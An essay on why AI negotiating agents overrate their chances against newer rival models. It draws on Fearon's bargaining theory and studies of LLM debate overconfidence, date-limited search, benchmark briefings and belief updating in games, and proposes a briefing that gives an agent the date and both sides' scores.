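Fearon did not think mutual optimism was enough to explain war. Rational opponents know there is only one true probability of victory, so each should treat the other's confidence as evidence. If the supplier's agent refuses a generous offer, for example, the manufacturer's agent should consider whether the supplier knows something it doesn't.

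On this view, two fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate. Lasting disagreement therefore requires private information, and both sides could avoid a damaging fight by sharing it. Fearon argues that they don't because each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans, so neither can simply believe the other. Fearon notes that research on lawsuits developed similarly. Early studies explained trials by the two sides' conflicting expectations, and later ones traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each case.

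A model that knows its rival only from before an upgrade is in much the same position as Russia before its 1904 war with Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at fifty-fifty, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to well over 100%. Japan's leaders had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about how a decade of reforms and training had changed their own largely untested army. They could not just tell the Russians that their army was good, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them.

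The supplier's agent would face a similar difficulty if it tried to correct Astra's estimate. It could say which model it runs on, and Astra could look up the published test scores. But an agent running on a weak model could make the same claim, so Astra would have reason to doubt it. Fearon shows that a claim anyone can make without penalty can be worthless in this kind of bargaining, because if the other side conceded more to anyone who claimed to be strong, everyone would claim it.

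Fearon also disputed Blainey's suggestion that war requires a disagreement about strength. Suppose both agents in the billing dispute agree that each company has a 50% chance of winning and that a contest would cost the manufacturer $5,000. The supplier's cost is equally likely to be $5,000 or $20,000, and only the supplier knows which. The supplier will settle for $45,000 if its cost is low and $30,000 if it is high.

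If the manufacturer makes a single final offer of $45,000, the supplier always accepts and the manufacturer keeps $55,000. If it offers $30,000, the supplier accepts half the time and the manufacturer keeps $70,000. Otherwise they end up in a contest worth $45,000 to the manufacturer, so the lower offer earns it $57,500 on average. The manufacturer does better with the lower offer despite the risk of a contest, so an observer who saw the talks fail could not conclude that either agent had underrated the other.

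### Debates against a copy

Fearon's reply assumes rational opponents. Language models have not always learned from disagreement as rational opponents would, and they can be overconfident even with no reason to think their opponent is weaker.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates between pairs of different models from a group of ten. The motions were on public policy, such as whether US voters should be able to recall state governors. Each debate had three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The models wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so they placed the first bet before seeing the other side's arguments.

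The models' average bet on their own victory rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with bets above 75%. Reading an opponent's arguments should have brought the two sides' bets closer to a total of 100%, but the average total rose further above it.

The prompts did not name the opponent, so these results could reflect a belief that the typical opponent is weak. Prasad and Nguyen removed that possibility by having models debate copies of themselves. They told each model that its opponent was an equally competent copy, and in one version they added that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. They also ran debates between copies in which they told each model that it faced a highly skilled debater. The last column shows the result of applying the bargaining formula to the average closing bets.

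| Opponent | Opening bet | Closing bet | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model, not named | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| A copy, described as one | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.50 |
| A copy, with the odds given as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.14 |
| A copy, described as highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 0.41 |

Stale information cannot explain overconfidence when a model has been told that its opponent is a copy of itself, because the two are equally strong whatever the model believes about its own strength. The average model's confidence was still 14 points too high at the start and 25 points too high at the end. If these models had been bargaining with their copies, their average closing bets would have ruled out a settlement unless the contest cost the two sides combined at least half of what was at stake.

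An advantage for one side of the motion can't explain it either. In the debates between different models, a panel of AI judges gave the opposition 71.7% of the wins. If the opposition had the easier task, it could reasonably have bet 70%, but the other side should then have bet 30%.

Some of the excess may come from the betting itself. One model reasoned that its copy would bet high and that it should therefore bet the maximum. Such strategic betting seems to have been a minor factor. When another model compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning, it judged that 86.1% of the bets against declared copies matched that reasoning and 11.6% were too high. A more likely cause is that a debater judges its own arguments by the same standards it used to write them. The models may also have been turning a vague "probably" into a number, since people often use the word for a chance of about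 70%. Human debaters make a similar mistake. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

Telling the models that their opponent was highly skilled hardly changed their opening bets, although their confidence then rose less than when they were told they faced a copy of themselves. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise more. With that instruction, the average bet against a copy rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

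Confidence also varied considerably between models. When models were told they were facing a copy of themselves, opening confidence in winning was 76.7% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, 56.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Prasad and Nguyen told o3-mini that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, it bet 50% in every opening and closing round. They ran the experiments between February and May 2025, and developers have since replaced these models, so current ones may be better calibrated.

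If current models still behave this way, Astra and Opus 5.5 could both refuse a reasonable settlement even if each knew the other's exact test scores. Each might be just as confident against a copy of itself, so refusing wouldn't necessarily mean that it underrates its rival.

A direct test of whether models underrate newer opponents would have to separate general overconfidence from misjudgment of the strength gap. An experimenter could prompt an older model to estimate its chance of winning against a copy of itself and against a named, newer model, then run enough contests to measure the true rates. Suppose the model estimates 64% against the copy, where the true rate is 50%, and 60% against the newer model, where the true rate is 36%. Its estimates are 14 and 24 points too high, respectively. The 10-point difference would be an estimate of how much of the error about the newer model comes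 from misjudging the strength gap.

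## Correcting the estimate by briefing, search and observed play

A model can correct an outdated estimate of its rival during a dispute, but it must notice that its information may be old, obtain newer information, believe it over its memory, and act on it. In the billing dispute, Astra could fail at any of these steps. It might never consider that the supplier's agent could be newer than the models it read about. It might search for test scores and find last year's, or find current ones and distrust them. Or it might correctly conclude that the two agents are equally capable and still reject the even split.

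Such a chain can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 41% of the time. A briefing, which is information that someone else places in the model's context, removes the noticing and obtaining steps. The model would then only have to believe the briefing and act on it, which it would do 64% of the time if each step were still 80% reliable.

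### What developers tell their models about newer ones

The simplest way to remind a model that its information may be old is to give it the date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt, partly to give Claude current information about Anthropic's models. In the version dated November 9, 2026, published in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Opus 5 its name, the date and its reliable knowledge cutoff, the end of May. It asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from May would if talking to someone from today. When newer information might exist, the model should say so and direct the user to web search.

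That guidance suits a chat with a person who can turn on search. An agent bargaining with another agent has no one to ask, so it has to apply the warning to its own reasoning. Knowing the date may not be enough, since a model can state the correct year and still use verb tenses that imply an earlier one.

Anthropic also lists its newest models in the prompt and keeps the list current. The October 30 version listed Claude Fable 5.1, and the November 9 version listed Fable 5.2, which came out that day. Neither version mentions any other company's models. The prompt therefore shows Opus 5 that newer Claude models have come out since May, but Opus 5 has to infer the same about GPT and Gemini.

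An earlier prompt was more one-sided. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, Anthropic told Fable 5.1 that it was "the most intelligent generally available model". Anthropic may have meant only among Claude models, since the prompt's next paragraph limits a similar claim to them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Whichever model was stronger, this prompt gives a model a reason to rate itself highly and no new information about its rivals. That can widen its estimate of the strength gap, even if every statement in the prompt is true.

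Most business agents never receive these prompts, because Anthropic's updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes only a version that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and its private versions may contain different instructions on when to search.

Other developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the prompts for its Grok models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. But OpenAI's API adds the date to each request, so Astra's input would probably include the December date even if the manufacturer left it out.

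### Finding current information by search

Even when a model treats its information as possibly outdated, a search for something newer can return old pages. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They removed half or three-quarters of the words from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked the agents to restore them using Google. The search returned only pages from before a cutoff date, set at three years before the paper's publication, at publication, or three years after.

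The date limit affected how well the agents restored the text, though less so for the more capable models. When a search found little of use, the agents relied on what they remembered. That is reasonable for a paper from 2015, but with a rival released last month it would bring back the outdated estimate that the search was supposed to correct.

In another test, the agents chose among search tools that each covered a single year. By default they used the most recent one. When Xian and colleagues told them to reason step by step about the choice, GPT-4 Turbo tried other dates and did better. When it completed abstracts of 2015 papers with half the words missing, the similarity between its text and the original rose from 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.79 to 0.61. These models are old, and completing abstracts has little to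 do with assessing rivals, but the result suggests that an agent needs some skill to use dates well in a search.

An agent looking up Claude Opus 5.5 would face a similar problem. People have had more time to review older Claude models, so a search for "Claude" could return the same outdated information as the training data. The agent would need to search for the exact version and check the date of each page. It would also need to know its own score, but free web access barely changed models' estimates of themselves in Variengien's experiment.

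### Briefing a model with other systems' scores

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, provide the best evidence that a briefing can correct estimates of AI systems' capabilities. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They tested the models on a question with known answers by asking what share of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark each of 20 AI agents had solved.

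For each prediction, Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's result and showed the model the other 19 results, along with descriptions of the agents. They asked five copies of the model, each in the role of a different security expert, to predict the hidden result, and averaged the answers. The copies did not see one another's estimates in this test. Separately, Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state each agent's result from memory.

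The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| With the briefing | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| With the briefing, only agents whose results appeared after the model's cutoff | 5.3 (11 agents) | 6.7 (8 agents) |

When GPT-5.1 estimated from memory, it did little better than always guessing the average of the other agents' results, which gives an error of 20.0 points. The briefing reduced GPT-5.1's error by about three-quarters and Opus 4.1's by almost two-thirds.

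Most of this improvement held for agents whose results were too recent to be in the training data. Errors for those agents were somewhat larger, though Lorenz and Fritz found that the differences from the full set were within the margin of error. But the full set includes the newer agents, which narrows the difference. The averages imply errors of about 3.5 and 3.7 points for the older agents, so both models were probably less accurate on the newer ones. With only eight or eleven agents in the comparison, a moderate drop in accuracy would be hard to detect. Even so, the largest of these errors is half of Opus 4.1's error when estimating from memory.

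Two other benchmarks came out after both models' cutoffs, so the models could not have recalled the results. Their errors on these benchmarks were between 4.9 and 6.1 points. Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the five models tested that does not reason at length before answering, had an error of 10.8 points on Cybench, more than twice that of any other model. A company that runs its agent without reasoning to save money may therefore get less out of a briefing.

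#### Why the briefing needs both names and scores

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with anonymous labels for the agents, the benchmark or both. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, and describing the benchmark made almost no difference. The correlation between predicted and true results on Cybench was −0.22 with everything anonymous and 0.97 with all the information.

The design of the test can produce a negative correlation between guessed and actual scores. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and a model that knows nothing else about them guesses each hidden score by averaging the other two. It will guess 40% for the weakest agent and 15% for the strongest, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.

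A model can use the names to rank the missing agent among the others, and the scores to turn that rank into an estimate. One answer ranked GPT-4o below two Claude models that had scored 60% and 38% and above o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and estimated about 30%. Neither the names nor the scores are enough alone, since the models had the names when they answered from memory and their estimates were still off by 13 to 19 points.

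Some of the descriptions may have made the task too easy. The one for Claude 4 Opus mentions its "higher success rate", which would be a hint to a model predicting that rate. The published errors are also absolute, so they do not show whether the models tended to underrate the agents.

#### Rivals stronger than any in the briefing

The largest error on CyberGym, one of the newer benchmarks, came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent in the briefing. Lorenz and Fritz do not say whether the estimate was too high or too low, but an estimate that stays within the range of the examples will be too low for an agent above that range, such as a rival that has just taken the lead. Including the rival's own score in the briefing would fix this, though the experiment had to withhold that score.

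Two models can also extrapolate differently from the same briefing. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 a worksheet that listed 10 ransomware attackers before language models existed, and asked how many there would be if attackers had a very capable AI system. GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Opus 4.1's estimated 175, while human experts had estimated 30. Fearon's argument about war implies that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Models from different developers may not, so two agents could remain mutually optimistic after reading identical briefings.

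### When new information contradicts memory

A model can reject accurate information it has been given because of something in its training data. Willison, a software developer and blogger, describes how Anthropic stated in the system prompt for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Without that line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had newer training data.

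In this example, the model mistook a new fact for an old falsehood because of something true it remembered. Astra could make a similar mistake if the supplier's agent truthfully claimed to run on a model Astra had never heard of. Because Astra knows that negotiators bluff, it could easily take the claim for a bluff.

Some developers tell a model to trust its memory. Willison (2025) reported in July that xAI had instructed Grok not to trust web sources about its own identity and to "represent the identity you already know". xAI wanted to stop Grok from giving its surname as Hitler. The instruction protects a model against jokes and hoaxes about itself, but it would also stop the model from correcting its own mistakes. Grok 4.6, a later model, mistook itself for another company's product in the first Opper roundtable, and a web search could have corrected the error.

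A model that believed everything it was told would do worse, particularly in a negotiation. Anthropic asks Opus 5 to be cautious about text in a user's message that is presented as coming from Anthropic, and neither to confirm nor to deny claims it cannot check about events after its cutoff. This is a good defence against a supplier that exaggerates its agent's strength, but it leaves the model with its old estimate unless it searches.

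Models respond to new facts in a briefing they have reason to trust. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.1 forecast how much ice sheets would contribute to rising sea levels, then repeated the forecasts with measurements from after 2018 added to the system prompt. The median forecasts fell by 11 to 28%. They do not claim that this was the right amount. It was also a fairly easy case, because the measurements did not contradict a particular figure that the model remembered.

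An experimenter could measure the harder case by asking a model for a rival's score before and after showing it a published figure:

w = (new estimate − old estimate) / (published score − old estimate)

If the model first guesses 60%, then reads that the true score is 80% and changes its guess to 65%, then w, the weight it gives the new information relative to its memory, is 0.25. Repeating the test with the same figure in the system prompt, a search result or a message from the opponent would show how much w depends on the source.

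#### Models that learn their names halfway through

A second roundtable, published by Opper (2026), shows how differently models can respond to the same type of news. The user told six models that they dated from 2026 and asked them to estimate their coding ability. The models learned their own names before the second round.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both raised their estimates and rated themselves as probably at or near the frontier. Kimi K2.6 replied that its name did not change its estimate, because its training data contained no test results for such a model. Grok 4.3 continued to describe its abilities as those of a 2023 model.

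This was one session, and the models also read one another's answers, so it cannot establish that the names caused the changes. The reasoning still shows that a test score would have helped both Opus 4.8 and Kimi. Opus 4.8 argued from its name that it was several generations beyond the "Opus 4.x line", although 4.8 belongs to that line. Kimi was right that a name without scores is little evidence of ability, but it could have inferred some progress from the year.

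### Learning from the opponent's moves

If the supplier keeps its model secret, Astra can still learn from how the other agent behaves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a model forms a belief about an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

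The model was small, with 14 billion parameters, and its developer had distilled it from DeepSeek R1. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against opponents with fixed strategies and saw the moves of the last ten rounds. Das and Dube split the model's written reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model which strategy its opponent was using and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

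The model quickly recognised opponents that always cooperated or always defected. It had much more trouble with tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended its reasoning with the wrong belief. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had held the correct belief earlier in the same reasoning.

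The model's own moves partly caused the error. When it defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, so the record filled up with mutual defection and the model increasingly concluded that its opponent always defects. After ten such rounds, the two strategies look identical in the history the model can see, so part of the error comes from a lack of evidence. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and watching the reply, but it usually kept defecting. It also expressed less confusion as a game went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

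The same thing could happen in the billing dispute. If Astra decides early that the supplier's agent is stubborn and so rejects all its offers, an agent that responds in kind will become stubborn, and Astra will seem to have been right. Astra could test its belief by making a small concession.

In two-player poker, the cards a player can see rule out some of the hands an opponent might hold, and the opponent's bets should narrow the possibilities further. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs about its opponent's hand with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the bets.

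The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation from the cards alone. When its beliefs did change, the changes were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). The model also overrated its opponent's cards, giving weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Failing to learn from an opponent's behaviour therefore does not always lead to underrating the opponent.

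In a different set of games, the same model, Llama, changed its beliefs by about the right amount after each move in the early rounds, but too little later. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games with two possible moves. They trained probes, simple formulas that read a quantity from a model's internal activity, to recover each model's beliefs about its opponent. By round 10, the correlation between the changes in the models' internal beliefs and the correct changes had fallen below half its initial value.

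The probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves more easily than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent could exploit this pattern by making a strong first impression. A supplier's agent that opened with an expert reading of the contract might seem strong for the rest of the dispute, even if it argued badly in the middle.

These studies used small or older models, and the hidden facts were strategies and cards rather than capabilities. A model might judge an opponent's capability from its arguments more easily than it infers a strategy from a list of moves. But a dispute may be short, and a few errors or good points are weak evidence of a system's general capability, whereas a published score summarises performance on hundreds of questions.

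### From an accurate belief to a better move

Correcting the estimate achieves nothing if the model then makes the same move as before. Sobotka and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the models' moves with the best reply to their own beliefs:

best reply = the move a that maximises Σ b(m) × u(a, m)

Here b(m) is the believed probability that the opponent makes move m, and u(a, m) is the payoff from answering m with a. Suppose move A scores 10 points if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while move B always scores 6. A player who believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time should choose A, which is worth 7 points on average. If the believed chance is 50%, A is worth only 5 points on average, and the player should choose B.

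The three models often failed to make this last calculation. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more than it did by playing the best reply to the belief that the probes recovered. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the best possible play, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34. It would have scored above 97 if it had always played the best reply to its own internal beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues found the same gap with the beliefs that the models stated when asked, so it does not depend on probes, which may recover information that the model never uses and so does not really believe. When they wrote the recovered beliefs into the prompt, much as a client might in a briefing, the models' moves changed considerably but did not consistently earn more.

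The models had to answer with only a single letter, which left little room to calculate. A model that reasons first may do better. In Das and Dube's games, where the model did reason, it usually formed its belief before it chose a move. Against tit-for-tat, it was more likely to choose the best move when that belief was correct.

Reasoning at length did not solve the problem in negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over ten terms of a car deal, such as the price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had private priorities, and in some negotiations one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination and found the same pattern with DeepSeek R1.

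The informed agents understood the list and identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their reasoning. But the information mostly helped buyers, whichever side had it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

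own gain = (1/K) Σ s × Δ

Δ is the change in a term since the negotiator's last offer. In the concession, d is the direction (+1 or −1) in which the negotiator believes the other side wants the term to move. The own gain covers the K terms most important to the negotiator, and s is the direction in which the negotiator wants each one to move.

Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and every term is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the seller cuts the price by 0.1, the concession is 0.1 and its own gain is −0.05. If it instead delivers 0.2 sooner and raises the price by 0.1, the concession is 0.2 and its own gain is +0.05. A good negotiator looks for trades like the second, where both numbers are positive. The informed agents made concessions on what the other side wanted but did not reliably ask for anything valuable in return.

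Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The agreements depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the two sides valued. If billing disputes work the same way, the supplier's opening offer could matter more than anything Astra knows about the supplier's agent.

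A list of priorities is different from an estimate of strength, and models appeared better at acting on their beliefs in other experiments. The models Barkan and colleagues tested accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally, given their own estimates of success. The models Zhang and Sarkar tested usually chose the right reply when the prompt stated how deeply the opponent reasoned. In both cases, getting from the belief to the decision took few steps. A negotiation over ten terms requires many more, and the models had to work out for themselves what the information implied.

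### What to put in a briefing

A useful briefing for Astra would contain the date, Astra's own name and version, and comparable scores for both sides. It should also state what those facts mean for the decision. The manufacturer could write something like this, with real results in place of the invented ones:

> Today is December 5, 2026. You are GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Your training data ends on April 30, 2026. The supplier's agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which was released after that date. On the same test of contract questions, you scored 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75%. In past disputes between these two models, each side won about half the time.

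No published experiment seems to have tested a complete briefing of this kind, but there is some evidence for each part. The date and the cutoff let Astra calculate how much progress it has missed. It needs to be told its exact version because models tend to know only their family. Scores matter most, since in Shan and colleagues' tests, published results on other benchmarks ordered 83% of the pairs of newer systems correctly.

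The briefing should give the model's own score as well as its rival's, because recent models underestimate their own. Both should come from the same test under the same conditions, or from a common scale such as Epoch AI's index. The briefing should also name both models. Models favoured their own answers even with the names hidden, and Lorenz and Fritz's models needed names to make sense of the scores.

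The manufacturer also has to explain what each number measures. One of Lorenz and Fritz's worksheets stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five copies of each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, whereas the human experts had started from $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every copy started close to the intended figure. A careless briefing could mislead Astra in the same way, for example by giving one model's score on a single attempt and the other's best score from ten attempts.

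If the supplier won't name its model, the manufacturer can give Astra a list of the strongest current systems and their scores. Astra would still have to guess which one it faced, but it would base that guess on December's frontier rather than April's.

If the manufacturer states the odds, Astra doesn't have to work out its chance of winning from scores. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were much less overconfident against a copy of themselves when the prompt also gave the odds as even. The manufacturer could also state the least that Astra should accept, so that Astra only has to compare that figure with the supplier's offer.
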